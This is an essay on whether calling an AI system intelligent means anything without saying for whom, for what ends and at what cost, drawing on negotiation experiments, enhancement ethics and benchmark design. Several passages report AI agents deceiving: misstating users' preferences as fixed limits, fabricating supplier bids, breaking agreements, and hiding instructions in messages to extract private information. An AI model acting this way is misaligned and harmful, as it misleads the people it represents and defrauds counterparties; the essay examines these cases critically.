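# Whether AI "intelligence" can be assessed without saying for whom, for what ends and at what cost

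## What is being asked when an AI system is called intelligent

Researchers, companies and journalists describe artificial intelligence (AI) systems as more or less intelligent, rank them by test scores and treat each higher-scoring version as an improvement. Critics object that calling something "intelligence" or "enhancement" does not evaluate it until someone specifies who benefits, what the ability is for and what people give up to get it. Others reply that researchers can define and measure an ability whether or not anyone should want it. The two sides often answer different questions, and their dispute involves the philosophy of language, ethics and test design.

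Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a market experiment that is a convenient example. In December 2025, Anthropic had its AI model, Claude, interview 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted the bargaining done. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude agents (programs that act for a person over many steps without asking at each one) then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on items including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, bargained for everybody. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees did not know that the models differed.

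Opus got better terms. The researchers compared sales of the same item across the four markets and estimated that an Opus seller received $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic conceded that the averages may overstate Opus's advantage, because the completed deals were not a random sample and Opus agents may also have been better at spotting promising ones.

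Is Opus the more intelligent negotiator, the better one, or both? Anthropic put "smarter" in quotation marks but, in the same sentence, called the results for Opus users "objectively better". On price alone, every extra dollar the seller gets is a dollar the buyer pays. The beneficiary, meaning the person for whom the ability or its use is good, is the seller of the bike, not the colleague who would pay $27 more for the same broken bike. Some of the advantage may have been more than a transfer between buyer and seller. In the mixed markets, Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users, and a trade that would not otherwise have happened can leave both sides better off. But some of those trades may have gone to an Opus user instead of a Haiku user.

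Even for the user, "better" here can mean making more money or being happier with the result. Opus users made more money, but it is much less clear that they were happier. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

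### Three claims in one slogan

"For whom, for what ends, at what cost?" condenses the questions Carrico (2013) asked about talk of human enhancement in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*. When applied to the negotiating agents, the slogan can express a claim about meaning, about evaluation or about measurement.

According to the meaning claim, "Opus is more intelligent than Haiku" has no definite meaning until someone specifies at what, for whom and within what limits. On this view, the sentence is like "this flat is closer", which is neither true nor false until the speaker adds what it is closer to.

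According to the evaluation claim, even if everyone agreed on what "more intelligent" means and that Opus is more intelligent, it would not follow that Opus is good to have, whether for the user, the person on the other side of the deal, or a market in which both sides feel they must pay for the stronger model.

The measurement claim concerns three choices that examiners must make before they can score a system: the tasks, the rule for what counts as doing well, and the budget of time, money and computing power the system may use. In Project Deal, the task was trading belongings with colleagues, and the researchers measured dollars, deals and satisfaction. The agents worked from interviews of under ten minutes and could not consult their users afterwards.

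A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others, though an argument for one is easily mistaken for an argument for the rest. For example, someone might adopt the Legg–Hutter measure, which defines intelligence as weighted average reward over all computable environments. On that view, the word has an exact meaning with nothing left to specify, and nobody selects tasks because the formula includes them all. (Whether the formula avoids all choice is disputed.) The same person can think that a highly intelligent system would be a disaster to own, and so accept only the evaluation claim.

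Somebody else may think that "intelligent" is like "healthy" in having a settled meaning and always being a term of praise. That person rejects the meaning claim and the evaluation claim. The measurement claim still holds, because a doctor who knows what health is, and is in favour of it, still has to decide which tests to run and which readings count as normal.

Holding the meaning claim alone is odder, but coherent. On this view, "intelligent" is incomplete by itself, and the completed sentence is praise because it includes whose good the system serves, as in "intelligent at getting pensioners a fair price, at a fee they can afford". Someone with this view can also accept that the Legg–Hutter formula fixes a score without anyone choosing tasks, and deny only that ordinary speakers mean that score by "intelligent".

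The evaluation claim and the meaning claim need different evidence. The $27 on the bike supports the evaluation claim because it shows a more effective agent leaving somebody worse off. It doesn't support the meaning claim. If anything, readers find the story easy to follow because they already have some idea of what a more capable negotiator is.

### Capability, propensity and impact

A system's capability is what it can do under stated conditions, its propensity is what it tends to do, and its impact is what its use brings about. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes "can" from "tends to" in almost those words. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters with the example of a program that assigns staff to tasks. The program may be able to find the most productive arrangement but keep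 producing unfair or inferior ones because of a bias about age or gender, and making it more capable would not fix this.

The same researchers gave the contrast a mathematical form. For capability they used a standard model from item response theory, the branch of psychological testing that relates a person's ability to the difficulty of a question:

probability of success = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it always increases with ability.

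With a propensity, too much can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiplied two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit l and one that falls at an upper limit u:

probability of success ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

In this version θ is the strength of the tendency, and a rescaling makes success certain midway between l and u. The researchers illustrate this with a choice between a sure $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so an agent does badly if it is reckless and chases the $500 or overcautious and takes the $10. In tests on six families of language models, the researchers predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone.

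The task sets the limits of the band. Taking the sure $10 is a mistake only because somebody has decided that average winnings are what count. For someone who needs exactly $10 for the bus home, it is the right choice.

Bargaining agents have propensities too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) held the private information in each negotiation fixed and varied whether the user was present. Agents presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17.35% of negotiations with the user present and in 2.92% without. One user described a target as "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Presenting preferences as limits had almost no relation to the outcome (a median correlation of 0.08), so the agents misstated their users' wishes for hardly any gain.

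A second experiment by the company, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), allows a rough comparison between changing an agent's instructions and changing its underlying model. Employees in six offices sent agents to trade books for them. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, 201 people took part, and half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were told to trade while also making sure that everyone went home with a book. The considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones. But ruthlessness raised the score, which was based on Claude's own ranking of the books, by only 0.02 points, while running on Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

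A different model may bring different habits as well as more skill, so propensity may account for part of the 0.12 as well as for the 0.02. In Project Deal, an Opus agent opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed; a Haiku agent opened at $40 and ended at $35. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in a controlled bargaining game accurately inferred the other side's preferences but did not reliably use them to get better deals, and that their agreements depended heavily on the opening offer. If Claude agents behave in the same way, part of the Opus premium comes from opening at a higher price.

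The evidence on manner is mixed. Anthropic found no significant benefit from aggressive instructions after accounting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave them. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyzed more than 120,000 negotiations between agents with prompts written by competition entrants. It found that, when negotiations ended in a deal, dominant agents claimed more of the value and warm agents claimed less.

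Capability also depends on the stated conditions. After a five-minute chat, the agents in the book trade ranked the two books in a pair as their users would have 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents did not know about their users, and much less to how they traded. A longer chat might have made the same models look like better representatives.

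An AI system can affect people who never chose it, and its impact can change while its capability stays the same. In Project Deal, sellers using the same model, Opus, got an average price of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the gap is only suggestive because the goods may have differed between the two groups. A columnist argued in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* that haggling agents could escalate a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. No test of a single agent would detect this effect. Impact also depends on the setting. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that the same skill at classification has a different significance in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

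### Benchmarks, success standards and composite scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The scoring rule contains a success standard, which determines whether an attempt counts as a success. Some success standards are very simple. In the simulation described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs.

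A simple standard can leave a lot out. Andon Labs, the company that runs the simulation, had a later model, Claude Opus 5, operate a vending business in competition with other agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. If only the final balance counts, such conduct lowers the score only when it loses money. If a broken agreement voided the run, the same year of trading would count as a failure.

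Negotiation raises the same difficulty. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages that pushed its opponent to reveal private information. Whether that is skilled negotiating or cheating depends on the standard of success, and cannot be determined from the price the agent obtained. Even honest agents can be judged by several standards. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) scores agents on how far buyers push prices down, how much profit sellers make and how often the parties reach a deal. A seller that never gives way could do well on profit per sale but badly on the number of sales.

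To make a composite score, somebody weights the results on several tasks or benchmarks and adds them into one number. Suppose an assistant scores 80 out of 100 on bargaining and 60 on reading contracts. With equal weights, its composite score is 70. If bargaining counts three times as much, the score is 75. The same assistant gains five points only because somebody decided that bargaining matters more than reading contracts.

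A system's score can also differ from its capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. A system can have a capability and still fail to show it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe newer methods that try to estimate the capability itself. Researchers write a detailed scale for each kind of demand a task can make, have a language model rate every task on it, and estimate a system's capability from how its success rate falls as the demands rise. The estimate is supposed to hold whatever mix of tasks a benchmark contains. This challenges the view that every measurement merely reflects the examiner's choice of questions, although people still have to choose how to write the scales and what counts as a correct answer.

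### Five positions

Critics of enhancement talk argue that something is an enhancement only for someone, toward some end and at some cost. Some philosophers treat "intelligent" as a thick concept, like "cruel", so that calling a system intelligent both describes and praises it. Defenders of neutral description argue that people can state and test what a system can do without approving of it. On the view behind the Legg–Hutter measure, intelligence is the ability to reach goals of any kind in a wide range of environments. Opponents hold that intelligence includes choosing good ends, so a system highly skilled at pursuing worthless or harmful ones lacks part of it.

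## The argument that nothing is an enhancement as such

The argument against speaking of enhancement without qualification was first made about people, not machines. In a 2013 essay, Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized futurists, from consultants who forecast technology for companies to transhumanists who hope to use it to exceed human limits. He complained that bioethicists, politicians and chief executives speak of enhancement as though everyone already agreed on what would be better. He thought they should have to say who is enhanced, for what outcome, in the service of which values, at what cost and with what risks.

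His reason is that no training suits every profession and no change helps with every outcome. He wrote that there are "always only enablements freighted with disablements". Some disablements are direct, such as damage to an athlete's health. Others are opportunity costs, meaning the value of the best alternative a person gave up. Someone who spends her twenties training for the high jump can't use that time to learn Portuguese, even if the training never injures her.

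Carrico argues that simply calling an athlete's training an enhancement ignores the disagreement people have, and should be able to have, about the value of competitive sport. Most people would readily use the word for training, drugs or surgery that makes someone a better athlete. Carrico mentions the risks to health and reputation, but he gives more weight to the fact that few people want to be athletes, fewer succeed and none remain athletes for life. He suggests that a character narrowed by discipline, in pursuit of a victory that rarely comes and never lasts, might be a catastrophe, though he doesn't insist that it is.

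Carrico makes the same point about schools. Teaching that raises pupils' marks in a compulsory examination may leave them less critical and less convivial. He grants that such teaching can plausibly be called an enhancement, as can cosmetic surgery that makes a patient look more like a celebrity and less like herself. He also grants that some capacity has grown. But he thinks the description persuades people at least as much because nobody mentions that the result is disputed as because of this growth.

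Carrico similarly argued that all progress is progress toward an end, so a country can make progress on equality, national income or reported happiness, but not progress as such. He allowed that people who share an end can argue sensibly about how to reach it, and that they can have good reasons for their ends which others come to accept. But he also held that ends themselves can only multiply or narrow, not progress. His argument doesn't need this further claim, which is doubtful. If good reasons can persuade a country to give up slavery, it is hard to see why nobody may call the change progress.

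He treated artificial intelligence as one more supposed improvement described without saying for whom, for what ends or at what cost. He wrote that its champions often have a reductive idea of intelligence that neglects its intuitive, social, bodily and historical sides. He read "superintelligence", the word for machine intelligence far beyond the human kind, as God's omniscience translated into pseudo-scientific language. In his view, futurists inflate ordinary problems, such as securing networks and making software easy to use, into a promise of transcendence.

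Carrico also mocked the idea that ever-faster chips would produce a superintelligent machine, comparing it to expecting one from a growing pile of abacuses. He wrote this years before programs could negotiate the price of a snowboard in plain English, and his remark that AI's champions had only ever failed has not held up. But his argument about enhancement does not depend on what engineers can build, because even if they build everything they promise, he can still ask whom it is for.

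### The argument in steps

Carrico did not number his premises, and he mixed claims about language with claims about power. One way to separate them is this:

1. (Meaning) To call a change an enhancement is to call it an improvement.
2. (Meaning) A change is an improvement only for someone, toward some outcome and by some set of values.
3. (Fact) Every change that helps with some pursuits hinders others, or uses up time and money that could have gone to them, and it carries risks.
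4. (Meaning, from 1 and 2) So "this is an enhancement" is incomplete until the speaker says for whom, toward what and by which values.
5. (Politics) People disagree about ends, and should be free to go on disagreeing.
6. (Politics) Unqualified talk of enhancement makes it look as though they agree.
7. (Politics) That appearance tends to benefit people who would do worse if they had to state their ends openly.
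8. (Politics, from 3 and 5 to 7) So people who propose an enhancement should state its ends, costs and risks, and those it affects should have a say.

Neither the conclusion about meaning (4) nor the one about politics (8) follows from the other. An optician who says that new glasses will improve your sight has left several things out, but they are clear from the setting, so nobody is misled. The statement "this course raises examination marks by ten points" is complete, but a minister could still use it to avoid discussing what schools are for.

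Premises 6 and 7 therefore need evidence about what speakers do and how audiences respond. Carrico claims, in a summary reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, that such language oversimplifies technological change and helps incumbent interests bypass democratic deliberation. His 2013 essay gives examples of broken promises, such as nuclear power "too cheap to meter" and automation that was supposed to bring leisure for all but instead accompanied a concentration of wealth. These examples show that grand promises can fail and that the gains can go to a few, but not that vague wording caused either result.

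Premise 1 has a possible counterexample. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) uses "biomedical enhancements" for alterations to healthy people and says expressly that he is not attributing any value to them. So a careful writer can use the word as a neutral label. Carrico could reply that readers will hear praise in it anyway. Douglas's subject is also a change that should leave someone with morally better motives, so the adjective "moral" implies praise even if "enhancement" does not.

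The word "hinders" in premise 3 is also ambiguous. If it means that people always lose one ability when they gain another, the premise is probably false, since a child who learns to read does not obviously get worse at anything. If it is enough that the child could have spent the time on something else, the premise is true of reading, as it would be of any activity that takes time. But what the child gives up may be far too small to affect anyone's judgment of whether learning to read is an enhancement.

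### Three definitions of human enhancement

Bioethicists have tried to use definitions to settle some of what Carrico says speakers leave out. *When is diminishment a form of enhancement?* (Earp, Sandberg and colleagues, 2014) calls the simplest definition "functional-augmentative". Under this definition, an intervention is an enhancement if it makes a capacity better at doing what it normally does. Caffeine therefore enhances alertness and aerobic exercise enhances attention, whether or not the person benefits.

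The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) gives a second definition, which it describes as the usual one: enhancements are biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The entry concludes that no technology is an enhancement in itself. Surgery that strengthens a cyclist's ankle is treatment if the ankle was injured and enhancement if she only wants to win races. This is part of Carrico's conclusion, reached without relying on his politics.

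The second definition is mainly meant to tell doctors and insurers where their obligations stop, and it doesn't do this very well. *Well-being and enhancement* (Hirsch, 2025) discusses a much-cited example of two short boys, one with a hormonal disorder and the other with genes that make him short. Growth hormone would be treatment for the first and enhancement for the second, although both may suffer the same bullying. Vaccines, which most people consider ordinary medicine, can raise resistance to disease above the normal level. Some critics ask whether powered wheelchairs should stop at the distance where a walker would tire, so as not to "enhance" their users. Knowing that a change goes beyond therapy doesn't settle whether it is good.

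The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Anders Sandberg and Guy Kahane propose a welfarist definition, under which a change in someone's biology or psychology is an enhancement if it increases that person's chances of leading a good life in their circumstances. Hirsch explains that they distinguish this from functional enhancement, which improves a power such as vision or intelligence. On their account, the same cosmetic surgery may be an enhancement for one patient and not for another. Likewise, raising someone's IQ from below average to average would not be an enhancement if it did not improve their chances of a good life.

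The welfarist account is close to the view of Carrico, who accused transhumanist advocates of enhancement of a de facto eugenics. Both hold that a greater capacity does not automatically make a life better, but they differ over who decides. Carrico objects to self-appointed elites defining what counts as enhanced, regardless of what informed, consenting people want for themselves, and he objects equally to conservatives defining what counts as natural. The welfarist definition specifies a beneficiary (the person changed) and an outcome (a good life), but nobody can apply it without some view of what a good life is. Hirsch argues that its proponents never made well-being clear enough to apply the definition, so the account fails to supply the shared definition they wanted. She would still treat well-being as a reason for or against a particular intervention, but would not use it to define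 enhancement.

Another difficulty is that the welfarist definition covers only the well-being of the person changed. Zohny (2019), in *Moral enhancement and the good life*, considers an intervention that gives someone better moral motives but makes their own life go worse. On the welfarist account this is not an enhancement, and Zohny argues that it would count as a disability, even if other people benefited. Welfarists can reasonably reply that benefits to others still count in deciding whether to go ahead. But then whether an intervention is an enhancement and whether to carry it out remain separate questions, even when the definition mentions well-being.

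The question "in the service of which values" is harder to answer when the enhancement changes the values themselves. Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that radical enhancement, to levels far beyond any human so far, would change the standards by which people later judged their decision to enhance. Someone who could expect to live for a thousand years might think about death and ambition in ways that make her former preferences seem quaint. Blackford finds it plausible that people can only choose by the desires and values they have now. He adds that most people are already somewhat open to their values changing, but doubts that this openness extends to such an unprecedented change. He sees some reason to go in small steps.

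He has also objected, in a comment for IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that the welfarist definition is so broad that it could cover nutrition, academic study and sports training. This is a problem for anyone who wants "enhancement" to pick out a special class of technologies, but it would hardly trouble Carrico, who took his own examples from sport and school.

### When a weaker capacity is the improvement

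If enhancement means a better life, then weakening a capacity can be an enhancement. Earp and colleagues, three of whom wrote the welfarist definition, defend this conclusion with several cases. Soldiers might take propranolol, a drug that can reduce the emotional force of wartime memories. A woman whose husband beats her might want a drug that weakens her love for him. Grief counsellors who feel their clients' pain too keenly can become too exhausted to do the job. Some people remember their own past in such detail that it interferes with everyday life.

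Earp and colleagues are concerned with cases in which remembering, loving or empathizing itself diminishes. They exclude cases in which something weakens only at a lower level. Ritalin, for example, limits the reabsorption of certain chemicals in the brain, but people take it to concentrate better, so the capacity that matters has grown. Diminishing a capacity can also help people who aren't sick. Concert performers take beta blockers to suppress ordinary nerves, which are a nuisance on stage. Earp and colleagues suspect that opportunities to benefit in this way are common where modern conditions differ from those in which humans evolved. A fight-or-flight response that once helped people escape predators may now mostly contribute to stress and heart disease.

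These examples don't show that the welfarist definition is correct, because someone who prefers the functional definition can easily describe every case, for instance by saying that the drug diminished the soldier's memory and that this was good for him. Some of the examples may not involve too much of a capacity, either. A soldier with intrusive memories arguably has too little control over what he remembers, and a powerful memory might do him no harm if he could call up the past only when he wanted to. The counsellor's empathy is harder to redescribe in this way, since the same feeling that she needs for her work wears her out. Earp and colleagues concede that many of these interventions are not yet feasible and that changing the environment is often better than changing the person.

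Still, their cases show that an increase in a capacity doesn't establish a benefit, though people often assume it does. They suggest that any trait probably has a range of levels that is best in given conditions, and that it can be too high or too low.

### Abilities that are useful for almost any plan

The strongest reply to Carrico is that improvements are indeed relative to ends, but that this doesn't matter much. In *From Chance to Choice* (2000), a book on genetics and justice, Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock, Norman Daniels and Daniel Wikler argued that some capacities are general-purpose means, useful for carrying out almost any plan of life. Memory and the ability to concentrate are plausible examples. A surgeon, a farmer and a nun have very different ends, but each would benefit from a good memory.

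If so, Carrico is right that there is no universal training for every profession, but wrong to infer that nobody can speak of improvement without naming the profession. The speaker can leave out the end because the answer would be the same for nearly any end. This especially helps parents, who have to make decisions for a child before anyone knows what the child will want. They can teach her to read without knowing whether she will be an engineer or a poet, and without pretending that everybody agrees on which is better.

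Defenders of this reply need not approve of all enhancement. Herzberg (2007), in *Genetic Enhancement and Parental Obligation*, credits the four philosophers with defending at length the view that whether a eugenic policy is permissible depends only on its particular features. Carrico would reject the word "eugenic" but could hardly object to examining those features.

Trade-offs are the first difficulty. A capacity considered on its own may be useful for almost any plan, but people get it through a drug, an operation or a course of training, which has other effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intervention that speeds up reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot considerably more likely to make errors. Longer life could come with a longer period of frailty. Anyone who claims that an intervention is good for almost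 any plan would have to show that the gain outweighs the side effects for almost all of those plans, which is much harder than showing that the capacity is useful.

Opportunity costs make this harder still. Suppose that six months of memory training would raise anyone's chance of success in their chosen career by five percentage points, and that six months of practice in the career itself would raise it by eight. A better memory would then be useful to everybody, but anyone who had to choose between the two, whether an engineer or a pianist, should choose practice. A general-purpose means has to be compared with the special-purpose means that the same time or money could provide, and it can be the worse choice in every case.

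This is a reason to check, but not to give up on the reply. A vaccine that costs little, takes ten minutes and prevents a serious disease would come out ahead in any sensible comparison. So would literacy for most people in most modern societies. Even if every gain has a downside, as Carrico assumes, some gains can far outweigh their downsides for almost everyone.

A more serious problem is that some advantages, called positional advantages, exist only because other people lack them. Suppose that ten equally good candidates apply for one job, so each has a 10% chance. One of them takes a drug that improves her interview performance and raises her chance to 30%, which leaves the other nine with about 7.8% each. If all ten take the drug and it works equally well for each of them, everyone's chance returns to 10%, but they have all paid for the drug and may sleep worse.

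Sport is full of such advantages. The Stanford entry gives the example of FastSkin swimming suits, which the International Olympic Committee made available to all teams at the Sydney Games. This dealt with the unfairness of only some teams having them, but if a suit takes the same amount off everyone's time, the same swimmers win the medals. Exams can have a similar problem. According to the entry, good grades are weaker evidence of learning when they come from drug-fuelled cramming instead of disciplined study. If enough students cram this way, universities will learn less from grades, and a student who studies honestly may have to do the same to keep her place.

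Most capacities, though, are useful in both ways. A better memory helps a medical student beat others to a place at a good hospital, and that benefit disappears if they all have better memories. It also helps her remember that a patient is allergic to penicillin, a benefit that goes mainly to patients and remains when every doctor has a better memory. Resistance to infection may be worth even more when others have it too, because they are less likely to pass the disease on. It would be a mistake, then, to dismiss an improvement because it gives people a competitive edge, or to measure its value to society by adding up what each person would pay for that edge.

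The general-purpose reply therefore defeats the claim that "enhancement" always needs an end attached, at least for cheap and safe ways of getting widely useful abilities whose value does not depend on being ahead. It is less effective against Carrico's political premises, because somebody still has to decide which plans of life are common enough to count toward "almost any", and a person with an unusual plan may be harmed by what is a general-purpose improvement for everyone else. Hirsch notes that, on the welfarist account, reducing someone's hearing can be an enhancement if they have to live with a great deal of noise.

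### From people to machines

The literature on human enhancement mostly leaves out electronic and robotic tools, though according to the Stanford entry they bring trade-offs of their own. What changes when a machine is improved instead of a person? Suppose a company releases a new version of a bargaining agent that gets better prices than the old one.

The functional definition applies as it did to people, because the new agent is better at bargaining. The beyond-therapy definition applies only loosely. Software has no health to restore, but engineers distinguish fixing a fault from adding a feature by comparing the program with what its designers meant it to do, so the designers choose the baseline.

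The welfarist definition can't be applied to AI without a new beneficiary. When a doctor changes a patient, the obvious first answer to "for whom?" is the patient, even if that isn't the whole answer. If an AI agent has no welfare (whether any AI system could is a separate dispute), a change can't be good for the agent, so one has to ask whether it is good for the user, the company that sells the agent, the person on the other side of the deal and anyone else affected. A change that benefits only others, which Zohny raises as a puzzle, is unusual in human enhancement but normal for machines.

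Earp and colleagues' argument about diminishment applies easily to AI. If Andon Labs' vending agent had been unable to fabricate supplier bids, it might have earned less, but its suppliers would have been better off. An owner who wanted to avoid lawsuits might have been better off too.

Opportunity costs are in one respect smaller for machines than for people. A person who trains for examinations for ten years can't also use those years to develop in some other way. A company can keep the old version of a program and run it beside the new one, so gaining one ability need not mean giving up another. But the money and computing power used to make the new version are no longer available for anything else, and the people who would have preferred another use for them may not be the ones who benefit.

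A general-purpose machine also serves many people's plans at once. Parents who give a child a better memory do not know what she will do with it, but she is one person. A company that sells a better AI negotiator may sell it to both the buyer and the seller in the same deal, and to a fraudster as well. A good part of the advantage may be positional, in which case each side's advantage would partly cancel the other's. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got lower prices from Opus buyers than from other buyers, which fits this explanation but is only suggestive.

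Consent also changes. Unlike a patient, who can refuse an operation, the employee who paid $65 for the broken bike never got the chance to refuse the seller's better negotiator.

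## The view that "intelligence" praises as well as describes

Some critics of AI research hold that ranking people or machines by intelligence already involves judging which abilities are worth having, and that researchers often make these judgments without acknowledging them. The word "intelligence" looks more neutral than "enhancement" because it seems to name something that people have more or less of, like height or speed, whether or not anyone wants it. "Enhancement" usually implies that something has got better, so Carrico could go straight to asking "for whom?"

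In philosophers' terms, the critics claim that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that thin words such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate something but describe very little about it, while thick words such as "selfish" also describe it. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put herself ahead of others. Williams described thick concepts as both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". The facts determine whether an act was cruel, and its cruelty often gives somebody a reason to respond.

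In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) compare "intelligent" with "open-minded". Calling someone open-minded describes how she responds to new evidence and also praises her for it. They argue that "intelligent" likewise describes what someone can do and expresses approval. They mean the sense in which one person can be more intelligent than another, not the sense in which people ask whether there is intelligent life on other planets. Much of their argument comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who in 2002 used feminist and antiracist research on IQ to challenge the idea that scientists can keep ethical and political values out of their work.

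### Whether the praise belongs to the meaning

Philosophers who agree that thick words convey approval or disapproval disagree about how they do so. On the most widely accepted view, a sentence using such a word is true only if the evaluation is correct. On the rival view, people merely tend to use these words when they approve or disapprove, and listeners recognize this.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives evidence for both views. Someone who says that mocking an insecure person for amusement is cruel but not bad in any way seems to contradict herself, as the first view predicts. But someone who enjoyed a carnival can complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that next year's will be. She seems to be using "lewd" in its ordinary sense without the usual disapproval.

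"Intelligent" seems to behave more like "lewd" than like "cruel". People can say that a burglar is highly intelligent and that this makes him worse without seeming to contradict themselves. In a 2020 study that the encyclopedia cites, Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found some evidence that people cancel the evaluation more easily with positive thick words than with negative ones, which would fit this example.

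A defender of the first view could answer that the burglar's intelligence is good in one respect, just as a murderer's knife can be a good knife. That may be right, but it makes the praise very weak. If we praise only the burglar's ability to solve problems when we call the burglar intelligent, then calling an AI system intelligent doesn't imply that anyone should be glad to have it.

For measurement, it matters more whether researchers can separate the descriptive part of the word's meaning and measure only that. Many philosophers read an argument by John McDowell as showing that they can't, because no purely descriptive phrase would apply to exactly the same things as a word that both describes and evaluates. Someone who didn't understand why people admire courage wouldn't know which new cases to call courageous. If this is true of intelligence, any neutral definition will include some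 things people wouldn't call intelligent and leave out others they would.

Scientists may not mind, since they often replace an everyday word with a technical one. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li discuss psychologists who propose replacing "intelligence" with the general factor, a statistic that sums up what scores on many different tests have in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that psychologists also study more specific abilities, such as working memory, and that the statistic leaves the boundaries of those abilities as disputed as before.

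### How values get into a measurement

The critics' case depends only partly on the meaning of the word "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe three points at which people who build tests for humans or machines make choices that the data can't determine.

One is the choice of which abilities to count. An IQ test can contain up to 15 kinds of task, such as finding what two words have in common or repeating a string of digits, and experts disagree about which abilities to include, even within one culture. The choice depends partly on what the test is for. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon designed the first IQ test in 1905 to find pupils with learning difficulties. British schools later used intelligence tests to sort children into longer, more academic courses or shorter, less academic ones, and doctors use cognitive tests to help detect dementia.

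In AI, SuperGLUE averages results from eight English-language tasks into one score meant to track progress toward general-purpose language understanding. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) instead uses tasks chosen to represent socially important uses of language models, including the detection of toxic language. It reports several kinds of result for each task and states what it leaves out. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li prefer HELM because it is open about its priorities, though they think nobody can avoid value judgments, including HELM's developers. As Anderson argued, even if there are value-neutral facts, researchers can't look for all of them and have to decide which are significant.

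Test makers also have to decide what would show that a test works. Researchers who train a model often check it on examples held back from the same collection, which shows only whether the results are consistent within that collection. They could instead ask whether the test fits a sound theory of the ability, agrees with other accepted tests, predicts something outside the test or holds up in ordinary life. A test can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Defenders of IQ tests often stress prediction, pointing out that scores are related to health, education and success at work. Those outcomes matter to the argument because people care about them, and if they cared most about predicting who would be a kind neighbour, they might choose a different test.

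Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add the argument from inductive risk, which comes from the philosophy of science. When a mistake would do serious harm, researchers should demand stronger evidence before they accept a result, and judging how serious the harm would be is partly an ethical matter. Values therefore play a part in deciding whether to believe an answer, as well as in choosing which question to ask.

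Finally, an established test can shape the work that comes after it. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low scores, those children may do worse in later tests and in their careers, and the first test will appear to have predicted an outcome that it partly caused. Something similar may happen in AI. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, the forerunner of SuperGLUE, involved matching sequences of words. Transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, are particularly good at extracting information from sequences. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how far the choice of tasks helped transformers to succeed, and which other designs researchers neglected as a result. They point out that nobody knows how well Bayesian models, which reason with explicit probabilities, would do with as much money and attention as neural networks receive.

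Researchers can study the mechanism in the school example, and some have studied how teachers' expectations affect pupils. The AI example is more speculative. Transformers may have become dominant because of the tests, because they suited the available computer chips, or because they were better, and the makeup of one benchmark isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The history of ranking people by intelligence

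*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) argues that people have used the concept of intelligence mainly to justify hierarchies. It begins with ancient Greece, where Plato recommended rule by philosophers, which would have been a radical change. Aristotle defended the existing order, holding that possession of reason separates natural rulers from natural slaves and that men generally have more of it than women.

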